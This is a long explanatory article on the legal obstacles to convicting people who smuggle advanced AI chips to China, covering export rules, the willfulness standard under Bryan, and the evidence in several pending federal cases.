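# Legal and practical obstacles to convicting AI chip smugglers

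## What prosecutors must prove in an AI chip export case

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to China. These chips are data-center processors, such as Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and B200, that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. Anyone who willfully exports them to China without a license commits a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

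Federal prosecutors have brought a series of AI chip export cases since the summer of 2025, some over a few hundred chips and one over servers worth billions of dollars. A company that ships chips without a license has not committed a crime if its customer deceived it about where they would end up, even if every chip went to China. Prosecutors must prove where the goods were really going and what the defendant knew about it, and these two points cause most of the difficulty in these cases.

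### The controls and the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which goods need a license for which destination. BIS extended them to AI chips on October 7, 2022. Its test at first combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, for Chinese buyers. A year later, BIS changed the test to cover those chips too, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

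The controls have changed several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which older requirements survived. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters still need a license when the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also extended the license requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and put controls on data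 centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A court judges a shipment by the rules in force on the day it left, so a prosecutor charging a 2023 shipment must rely on the 2023 rules.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For years BIS reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review, with conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. More powerful chips such as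 the B200 stay under the presumption of denial. An H200 still needs a license for China, so the change does not help a defendant who never applied for one.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes BIS to regulate controlled goods even after they leave the United States. BIS's authority covers exports, which are shipments out of the United States; reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country.

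One consignment can fall into more than one category, as in a Manhattan case over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which went first to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to a company elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and from there to China in unmarked boxes. The shipment to Taiwan was an export, and the later shipments were reexports. If the Southeast Asian company had given the servers to another user in its own country, that would have been an in-country transfer. The category affects licensing as well as how the charge is drafted. The January 2026 change covers only exports from the United States, so a presumption of denial still applies to an application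 to reexport an H200 from Southeast Asia to China.

### The elements of the crime

Congress defined the offense in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, which is part of ECRA. Its first subsection makes it unlawful to violate the statute, the EAR or a license, and then lists specific unlawful acts, among them lying on export documents and acting with intent to evade the rules. The second subsection makes those acts criminal when a person commits them willfully, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. For an unlicensed shipment of AI chips to China, the prosecution therefore has to establish that:

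- the goods were a controlled item;
- the defendant exported or reexported them, or attempted or conspired to do so;
- no license covered the shipment to its final destination, meaning the country where the exporter knew or intended the chips would end up, whatever the paperwork showed;
- the defendant acted willfully, that is, in the knowledge that the conduct was unlawful.

Prosecutors can charge people other than the shipper, such as warehouse owners, brokers and people who arrange inspections. One of the listed acts is buying, storing, transporting, financing or forwarding an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and the criminal subsection also covers those who aid and abet.

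Prosecutors also do not have to prove that anything left the country. In a Tampa case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the defendants completed two exports totaling 400 A100 chips, and law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors included all four in the indictment.

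Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English are charged with conspiracy in a case centered on two orders that were never filled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, priced at about $170 million and placed in the name of a Thai company. The buyers paid more than $20 million toward it, but the sale fell through after the chip manufacturer could not verify the Thai end user. A second order fell through the next spring. When a deal fails, prosecutors do not have to find chips inside China, but they have little except the defendants' own words and documents to show where the chips would have gone.

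ECRA also lets BIS impose civil penalties, after an agency hearing, of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That subsection does not contain the word "willfully," so a company may still face a large penalty for a shipment even if prosecutors cannot bring a criminal charge because they cannot show what the shipper knew.

### What proof beyond a reasonable doubt demands

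In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, and the jury must be unanimous. Some courts tell jurors that the evidence must leave them firmly convinced, but courts do not define the standard as a percentage. The defense does not have to prove anything. It can concede that the chips were controlled, left Los Angeles without a license and reached Shenzhen, and still win an acquittal if the jurors doubt that the defendant knew.

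The nature of the item is usually easy to prove, because Nvidia publishes the specifications of its chips and a government expert can compare them with the control list. Prosecutors must also show that the boxes held those chips, which concealment can make harder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a Houston case in which prosecutors allege that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", before the chips were shipped under paperwork for generic computer parts. It also reports that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. When agents have the chips, a false label does little to help the defense, and it may help the prosecution by showing that somebody had a reason to hide them. If the goods are already gone, prosecutors have to work out what was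 in the boxes from invoices and serial numbers. Orders can also be mixed, as in the Zheng case, where 600 of the 750 servers contained a chip that needed a license for China.

The lack of a license is even easier to prove. BIS issues the licenses and keeps the records, so a search of its files should show whether anyone applied. In a Los Angeles case against two people who ran a company called ALX Solutions, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* states in one sentence that neither the defendants nor the company applied for or obtained a license.

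But that sentence proves a violation only if the chips needed a license, which depends on their destination. On paper, the ALX shipments went to Singapore and Malaysia, and exports to those countries did not require a license at the time. If the chips had really been meant to stay there, exporting them would have been lawful. Prosecutors must therefore prove that the chips were meant for China, but the shipping records usually end before that leg of the journey. The complaint relies partly on payment records to fill this gap. The firms named as recipients never paid ALX, while companies in Hong Kong and China did, one of them sending $1 million in January 2024. (US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.) Such a payment is good evidence but not conclusive, since a Chinese company can lawfully pay for goods that another business will use elsewhere. A cautious smuggler can also arrange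 for the money to come from the transit country. In the case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California reseller, Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that more than $176 million came from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Taken alone, those transfers suggest that the goods were meant for Malaysia rather than China.

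State of mind is even harder to prove, because nobody can inspect it directly and prosecutors must prove it separately for each defendant. In the Manhattan case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged the diversion (sending goods to a destination other than the declared one) and deceived the company's compliance staff, in part by setting out thousands of dummy servers for inspection. On that account, the staff who approved the sales took part in the same exports as the men who arranged them, but only the men who arranged them committed a crime. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

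The two hard elements are also linked. A defendant who believed the chips would stay in Malaysia did not willfully send them to China, so proof of the real destination is of limited use until prosecutors show that the defendant knew it. Sometimes a single message helps prove both, though few defendants are likely to write one. Prosecutors in the Zheng case quote him telling Kelly to remove every mention of China from a draft sales pitch because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If the message is authentic and a jury reads it as prosecutors do, it is evidence of both where the chips were headed and whether Zheng thought the sale was legal.

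### Who builds the case

BIS has its own criminal investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement. By statute, they can issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, make arrests, run undercover operations and carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, investigates these cases under customs and smuggling laws, and the FBI does so as part of its counterintelligence work. The Defense Department's criminal investigators have joined several cases. BIS worked with at least one other agency on all five cases in the table below that were announced between August 2025 and March 2026. The Houston investigation involved the Dallas offices of BIS and Homeland Security Investigations and FBI offices in New York and Washington.

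The US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, brings charges, which investigators cannot do. Assistant US attorneys handle the case in court. In all five cases, they worked with lawyers from the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the Justice Department's National Security Division in Washington.

An investigation can start with an end-use check, cargo held at a port or a whistleblower, among other ways, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS often then pursues civil penalties while the Justice Department looks for evidence of willful or knowing misconduct. In July 2025, an American maker of chip-design software resolved civil and criminal cases together over exports to a blacklisted Chinese entity, with a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures.

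### From complaint to sentence

A federal case can begin with a complaint, a sworn accusation that supports an arrest. An agent sets out the evidence in an affidavit, and a magistrate judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a far lower standard than the one a jury must apply to convict. The Los Angeles case began with a complaint dated Friday, August 1, 2025. The next day, agents arrested one defendant, Shiwei Yang, and the other, Chuan Geng, surrendered. Both made an initial appearance on Monday, when the judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang. Neither entered a plea at that stage.

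To take a felony to trial, prosecutors need an indictment, the formal charge that a grand jury returns, unless the defendant waives it. The grand jury also applies the probable cause standard, and it hears only the government's side. After an arrest on a complaint, the government ordinarily has 30 days to obtain an indictment. Prosecutors can also skip the complaint and seek a sealed indictment first, so that nobody flees before the arrests. They did this in a Manhattan case. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the indictment was dated March 17, 2026, and that the court unsealed it on March 19. Agents arrested two of the three men that day, and the third remained a fugitive.

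The defendant answers the charge at arraignment. The two sides then exchange evidence and argue over what the jury may hear. A defendant may plead guilty at any point, often in return for the dismissal of some counts or a promise to cooperate. A guilty plea can come before the case is public. The Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, two months before the Justice Department announced the investigation. If the defendant does not plead guilty, the case goes to trial. After a conviction, a judge sets the sentence. The maximum terms in press releases are a poor guide to the time a defendant will serve. An ECRA conviction also brings forfeiture of the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the crime.

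Proving a chip export case takes time. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the broker in the Manhattan case signed a plea agreement in November 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027, almost 18 months after his arrest. Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling therefore comes from complaints and indictments, which give the government's account and have been tested only for probable cause.

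### The main cases

The values below are the government's, and they measure different things, so adding them together would be meaningless. The Tampa figure is money that came from China, because the Justice Department's announcement gave no total price for the chips. The Zheng figure is the price of an order that never shipped. The larger Manhattan figure is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought, and the smaller one is the value of what prosecutors say went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The Earthmade figure, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), is the value of the servers allegedly smuggled.

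| Case | Federal court | Date charged | Alleged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | Central District of California | August 1, 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | Middle District of Florida | November 13, 2025 | $3.89 million in wire transfers |
| Hao Global, Gong and Yuan (Houston) | Southern District of Texas | Hao Global and Hsu by October 10, 2025; Yuan November 28, 2025; Gong December 2, 2025 | At least $160 million |
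| Super Micro servers (Manhattan) | Southern District of New York | March 17, 2026 | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Northern District of Georgia | March 20, 2026 | About $170 million, order not completed |
| Earthmade Computer | Central District of California | September 29, 2026 | More than $300 million |

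## Proving that the defendant knew the export was illegal

Congress used the word "willfully" in ECRA without defining it, and the word has several meanings in federal criminal law. The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully*, a commentary on jury instructions, gives examples. In a securities fraud case, prosecutors need to show only that the defendant knew the act was wrongful, not that he knew it was unlawful. In a case over unpaid payroll taxes, they must show that he intentionally violated a known legal duty. The standard for health care fraud falls between these, requiring proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. Courts treat export crimes much like health care fraud, relying on a decision about a man who sold guns on street corners.

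### The rule from *Bryan*

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that to convict Sillasse Bryan of willfully dealing in firearms without a federal license, prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the license requirement. Bryan had used straw purchasers in Ohio to buy pistols that he could not buy himself, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns in Brooklyn. A jury convicted him although prosecutors had no evidence that he had heard of the federal licensing law, and the Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

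To act "knowingly," a defendant needs to know only the facts. A freight forwarder who knows that a crate contains H100s and is going to Shenzhen exports the chips knowingly, but he exports them willfully only if he also knows that the law forbids it.

In some earlier cases, on taxes and on splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting rule, the Court had required knowledge of the particular law, because those laws were so technical that people could break them while doing something that seemed innocent. Exporters can make a similar argument. Few salespeople could work out whether a chip needs a license, and an A800 that was legal to send to China in the summer of 2023 needed a license by the end of the year. But the Supreme Court reasoned that this danger of convicting the innocent disappears once a jury finds that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and that reasoning applies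 as well to chips as to guns.

The opinion also shows how prosecutors can prove such knowledge without a confession. In a footnote, Justice Stevens treated the defendant's use of straw purchasers and his promise to remove the serial numbers as evidence of it. Prosecutors in chip cases can make the same argument about shell companies and peeled-off labels.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Bryan*, asked which law a defendant must know he is breaking, since a man selling guns on a corner might know he is violating a quite different one. The Ninth Circuit later faced a version of that problem in a case summarized in Midpage's *United States v. Lucio Hernandez*. A man was on trial for transporting guns into California, and the jury heard evidence that he later distributed guns illegally. The judge gave an instruction based on *Bryan*. The appeals court reversed because the jurors could have convicted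 him for intending to commit the later crime. A defense lawyer in a chip case can make the same argument when the defendant's lies would also fit another offense, such as tax evasion or cheating a supplier.

### Export cases on appeal

ECRA dates only from 2018, so much of the appellate law comes from two older statutes that also punish "willful" violations. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis for most US sanctions, and presidents used it for years to keep the EAR in force. The Arms Export Control Act covers military goods.

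Appeals courts have applied *Bryan* to both. *United States v. Elashyi* (Fifth Circuit, 2008) has the facts closest to a chip case, because the defendants ran a Texas company that shipped computers to Libya and Syria. In *United States v. Mousavi* (Ninth Circuit, 2010), a consultant had agreed to help a Kuwaiti company do business in Iran. The court held that the government had to prove he knew this was unlawful, but not that he knew he needed a license. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in *United States v. Homa International Trading Corp.* (2004), a case about money transfers to Iran.

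John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. The university's export control officer had warned him about the project. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List, the official list of controlled military items. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Roth* (2011). In *United States v. Bishop* (2014), a State Department employee who had shipped thousands of rounds of ammunition to Jordan made much the same argument to the Fourth Circuit and lost.

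The government lost *United States v. Pulungan* (Seventh Circuit, 2009). Doli Pulungan had tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia without a license and had lied that they were going to Saudi Arabia. The lie resembled the concealment that convicted Bryan, but Pulungan had another reason for it, because he mistakenly believed that the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia. The Seventh Circuit held that this belief did not prove he knew the scopes needed a license, and it reversed the conviction. It also found that prosecutors had not properly proved that the scopes were a controlled item.

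*Pulungan* is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of *Bryan*, since a man who lies because he thinks he is breaking an embargo does seem to know that he is acting unlawfully. The Seventh Circuit wanted the guilty knowledge to match the rule that Pulungan actually broke. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to seek evidence that a defendant knew about restrictions on these particular chips, even in a circuit that does not strictly require it.

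### Willful blindness and the EAR's definition of knowledge

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a person who avoids learning the truth can still be guilty. The leading statement of the doctrine comes from a civil patent case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and held that the defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate action to avoid confirming it. The doctrine does not cover someone who merely runs an unjustified risk (recklessness) or fails to see a risk they should have seen (negligence).

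Suppose a broker thinks his Malaysian customer is almost certainly a front for a Chinese company, and he cancels a visit to the customer's data center to avoid finding out. A jury could treat him as knowing where the chips were going. If he never thought about it, he was careless, which is not enough to prove knowledge.

Even if prosecutors show that a broker was willfully blind to the destination, they must also prove that he knew the export was illegal. Courts usually apply willful blindness to knowledge of facts. The Third Circuit allowed a jury to apply it to knowledge of the law in a tax case, *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), but it is less clear how far that approach extends to export crimes. In conspiracy cases in the Second Circuit, which includes Manhattan, prosecutors can use willful blindness to show that a defendant knew what the conspiracy was for, but not that he agreed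 to join it.

The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The definition also covers variants of the term, such as "reason to know." This is useful to BIS in civil cases, many of which depend on what a company should have concluded from the facts it had.

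Meeting the regulatory definition of knowledge does not satisfy the criminal part of ECRA. Conscious disregard can amount to recklessness, whereas *Global-Tech* requires deliberate avoidance. The definition also concerns knowledge of circumstances, such as the buyer's identity or the destination, and an exporter can know these without knowing that the shipment is illegal. If a judge read the definition to a jury as the meaning of "willfully", the defense would have a strong ground for appeal.

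### The evidence and its innocent explanations

Prosecutors prefer messages to other evidence of knowledge, because people write them before they have any reason to prepare a defense. The defense can say that a message was a joke or a boast, that the translation is wrong, or that the rest of the conversation changes its meaning. Coded messages are harder for prosecutors to use. Two people who never write the word "China" may be hiding a crime, but traders also hide their customers' names from suppliers who might cut them out of the deal. Somebody usually has to explain the code to the jury, ideally a participant who has agreed to cooperate. EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, must testify if prosecutors ask him to. The defense will tell jurors that such a witness is hoping for a shorter sentence.

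A false invoice may have been meant to hide something other than an export violation. Importers understate values to save customs duty, and a shipper might describe servers as ordinary computer parts to deter thieves. The defendant may also say that somebody else prepared the paperwork. The details can help to decide between these explanations. A false price suggests tax evasion, but an accurate price with a false destination is much harder to explain except as an attempt to evade export controls.

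An earlier warning makes it harder to claim ignorance, as it did for Roth. Companies can receive warnings too. According to Fortune (2026), Super Micro settled export charges in 2006 over sales to Iran and created an internal export control program. Prosecutors could cite this history to argue that Wally Liaw, the co-founder now awaiting trial, knew that the government restricts server exports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers could reply that a 20-year-old case about Iran does not show what he knew about AI chips and China in 2024.

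Training records may also fail to prove that an employee knew an export was illegal. An attendance sheet proves that he attended a course, but the course may have been general or out of date, and the defense can also point to later changes in chip policy. The employee may also say he believed the sale was legal because the compliance department approved it. This is a good defense if he told the department the truth, but if he lied, the lie would help prove that he knew the sale was illegal.

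Lies to investigators are strong evidence because they are hard to explain as ordinary business. The Super Micro indictment describes a recording from December 18, 2025, in which Sun and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors also allege Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Still, people sometimes lie to officials out of panic or to protect an employer. A lie is also evidence of what a defendant knew on the day he told it, and the shipments may have left months earlier. Prosecutors can also charge the lie itself as a false statement, which requires proving that he knew it was unlawful to lie, but not that he knew the export was illegal.

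### Zheng, Kelly and English

The case against Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English depends on messages more than any other public AI chip case does. English ran a technology distributor in Georgia, Kelly ran a consulting and systems business in New York, and Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Despite the headline, the three were charged by complaint, not indictment. In early 2024, someone anonymously emailed BIS screenshots of emails and said that English's company was trying to send controlled computer parts to China. In February 2026, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his return from Rome and held his phone, which contained a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership."

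The dates matter, and so does who took part in each conversation. The table draws on CRN and the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

| Date | What prosecutors allege | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Kelly says the seller wants details of English's company, customers and revenue; English replies "I fake these weeks ago" | All three, in the group chat |
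| July 2023 | Zheng discusses what the chips are worth in China | All three, in the group chat |
| October 2023 | English orders 750 servers and certifies that they are not destined for China | English |
| January 2024 | The server company warns that sales to China are restricted | English, with Zheng and Kelly apparently copied |
| March 2024 | Kelly drafts a sales pitch that mentions China; Zheng tells him to take China out | Kelly and Zheng |
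| April 2024 | English seeks 500 more servers and certifies that a second Thai company is the end user | English |

Zheng's reply in March 2024 is the best evidence of willfulness in the case. He wrote "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," explaining that it would draw the US government's attention to an "embargo" violation. He did not name a statute or mention a license, but under *Bryan* he could have acted willfully without knowing about either. When Kelly answered that he had already told other people much the same thing, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us."

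Zheng's lawyers could say that an honest trader may also want to avoid an investigation. They could also cite *Pulungan* and argue that Zheng was worried about a rule that did not exist, since the United States has no general trade embargo on China. This argument is weaker for Zheng than it was for Pulungan, because the restriction on these chips was real and the server company had already told the group that the US government restricted sales to China. When he made the remark about evidence, Zheng may have believed that talking was harmless because the first order had already collapsed. That belief would not help him much against a conspiracy charge, because the crime is largely the agreement itself.

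Zheng sent his message five months after the first order, so it doesn't establish what he knew in 2023. The July 2023 chat about Chinese prices suggests that all three men expected the chips to go to China, but someone can know a product's price in China without knowing that selling it there is illegal. The defense would also want to know which chips Zheng had in mind. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the group wanted to buy A800s as well as A100s and H100s, and in July 2023 exporting an A800 to China did not require a license.

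Kelly's own draft is the main evidence against him. In it, he called China "a banned country for distribution" and asked for companies to act as a "pass through partner" for customers there. Kelly might say that he meant a ban by the manufacturer, which would be a matter of contract, and that people who think they are committing a felony do not usually describe it in a sales pitch. The server company's January warning makes it less likely that he meant only a manufacturer's ban, if he read the warning. After Zheng's reply, Kelly could hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility of breaking the law. But the government identifies English as the man who placed the April order, so prosecutors would need to show that Kelly was still part of the plan by then.

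English did not take part in the March exchange, so Zheng's message is weak evidence of what English knew. The evidence against English is what he signed. After the server company told him that China was "an embargoed country restricted by the US government," he came back within three months with a different Thai company and a new certification. If he knew the certification was false, it is hard to see why he would have lied about the end user except to get around the restriction he had just heard about. His remark about faking documents shows that he was willing to deceive a supplier, but under the reasoning in *Hernandez* that is different from intending to break export law.

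English also wrote the message most helpful to the defense. In the group chat he said, "Only thing I ask is nothing illegally is going on," and asked for this in writing because he could not risk his partnership with the supplier. A jury might believe that he sincerely wanted reassurance, or that he was worried and wanted a record to protect himself. The message also makes willful blindness harder to argue, because the doctrine concerns people who avoid asking questions, and English was asking one. Its value to the defense depends largely on when he sent it and whether anybody answered.

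On this evidence, the April 2024 order is a better basis for conviction than the larger one in October 2023, because it came after both the warning and the exchange about the pitch. Prosecutors have charged a single conspiracy beginning in May 2023, which lets them present everything to one jury. But they still have to prove that each man joined it knowing that the plan was unlawful.

In May 2026 Gerut reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. No indictment, plea or dismissal has become public since. June was well past the usual deadline of 30 days after arrest, so the deadline had probably already been extended, and the parties may have extended it again. Defendants often agree to extensions while they negotiate.

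### Middlemen who ask no questions

Much of the evidence against English exists because the seller asked him to provide a certification, identify an end user and explain the people copied on an email. Each time, he had to tell the truth, lie or drop the deal. A freight forwarder or small reseller may never face such questions. They might receive a crate, an invoice and an address in Kuala Lumpur, and send the crate there. If they suspect something, they have no reason to write it down.

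The two requirements of *Global-Tech* make it hard to convict a middleman who asks no questions. Prosecutors must prove that he actually believed the chips were probably going somewhere illegal, and a forwarder who handles hundreds of shipments a week can plausibly say that he had no view about this one. They must also prove that he did something to avoid finding out. Failing to ask is weak evidence of that, particularly in a business where people rarely ask. A middleman who asks and gets suspicious answers is therefore easier to convict than one who never asks.

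A reseller who sells servers to an American company has made a domestic sale, and he may also say that exporting them was the customer's responsibility. A high price does not prove that he knew of an illegal export, since AI chips have often been scarce and buyers have paid a premium for lawful uses too.

Prosecutors therefore look for evidence that a middleman was handling something other than routine business, such as an instruction to repack goods in unmarked boxes. BIS also sends letters warning companies that a particular customer or transaction raises concerns, and a forwarder who goes ahead after receiving one can no longer claim that he had no reason to question the shipment.

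This difficulty has already appeared in the case against Benlin Yuan, a Canadian businessman and a defendant in the Houston investigation. Prosecutors link him to inspecting chips rather than selling them. The complaint published by the Department of Justice (2025) accuses him of conspiring to violate ECRA. *Canadian businessman called national security danger* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that his lawyer complained at a hearing in Virginia that he had never heard an agent answer "I don't know" so many times. The magistrate judge told the prosecutor, "I don't think your evidence is particularly strong," but she found "just enough" for probable cause and let the charge proceed. Prosecutors often add evidence before trial, and they would need much more to convict Yuan.

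### The Ding acquittals

A jury's verdict may not settle the question of intent. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI infrastructure. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Only the espionage counts required a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

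Prosecutors had only to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In an earlier order, which Courthouse News reported, the judge ruled that they did not have to prove that the Chinese government sponsored the theft or that Ding disclosed the secrets to anyone. They had what the judge called "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, a company he was forming with a partner in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But they had no evidence that his colleagues there were affiliated with the government, or that he planned to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to the August ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

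ECRA has no such element, so if a defendant knowingly and unlawfully sends H100s to a private company in Shenzhen, prosecutors do not have to prove that he wanted to help the Chinese state. A chip smuggler therefore cannot use the argument that led to Ding's acquittals, and prosecutors in a chip case have little reason to try to prove a link to the Chinese government.

The part of the ruling about timing does matter for chip cases. Ding uploaded files to his personal cloud account in spring 2023, and at a hearing the judge said it was a "real stretch" to find that he already intended to benefit a Chinese government body then (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). Evidence about his later plans could not by itself prove what he intended when he uploaded the files. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also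 highlights the timing. In a chip case, the corresponding moment is when the defendant ships the goods or joins the plan to ship them. If a reseller learns a month after delivery that his customer sent the servers to China, he did not willfully export them, though he may commit a crime if he fills the next order.

Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). A judge can set aside a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have reached it, and the government can appeal such a ruling. By October 2026, Ding was appealing his conviction for the thefts, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

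## Proving that the chips were bound for China

In early 2024, exporting H100s from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur was usually lawful if a Malaysian company was going to use them. It was a crime if the exporter knew that the chips were going on to Shenzhen and that this was illegal. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the chips went on to China, or at least that there was a plan to send them there.

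Some exports to Malaysia did need a license even then. The requirement for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China dates from November 17, 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For a shipment after that date, prosecutors can prove either that the chips were going to China or that the customer in Malaysia belonged to a Chinese company. Ownership may be easier to prove than destination, because companies have to register. But a front company may have a Malaysian owner on paper, and the requirement doesn't cover earlier shipments.

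### The transit rule

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, exporting an item that will pass through one or more countries on the way to its destination counts as an export to that destination. Section 734.14 has a matching rule for reexports. Shipping a crate to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur is therefore an export to China, even if the crate spends a month in a Malaysian warehouse.

The rule covers goods that "will" pass through a country, so much depends on what people planned when the goods left. Suppose a California reseller ships 64 H100s to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and a year later the chips are running in a data center in Shenzhen.

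The reseller may have agreed to sell the chips to a Chinese buyer before he shipped them. In that case he exported them to China, and if he knew this was illegal, he committed the crime when the plane took off. The chips' arrival in Shenzhen is evidence of the agreement, but he would be guilty even if they had never arrived.

The Malaysian company may instead have bought the chips for its own use and sold them to Shenzhen six months later, when it ran short of money. In that case, the reseller's export was lawful, and the Malaysian company made an unlicensed reexport. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that chip and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods. The foreign reseller is liable too. BIS can impose a civil penalty on it without another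 government's help, but a criminal case requires an indictment and extradition.

The reseller may also have found out about the sale to Shenzhen only after it happened. His original shipment remains lawful, but the EAR forbid people to service, store or finance goods they know were exported illegally. He could commit a new violation by repairing those servers. Prosecutors would then charge the repair and would need evidence of what he knew on the day he did it.

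Finding the chips in Shenzhen doesn't show when someone decided to send them there, so prosecutors look for dated evidence. If a crate of servers left Kuala Lumpur two days after it arrived, the Malaysian company that received it probably never meant to use them. If the servers ran there for eleven months, a later decision to resell them is more likely. It also helps to know whether the company had a building with enough power for the servers, and whether a Chinese buyer paid before the shipment or long after it.

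### What the ALX Solutions evidence proves

The Los Angeles case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, illustrates how much a false declaration can prove. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The Sun Malaysia's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the chips included H100s. Press reports on the complaint also described a $28.4 million invoice that named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer posted there could not find the company at its listed address or confirm that the goods had arrived.

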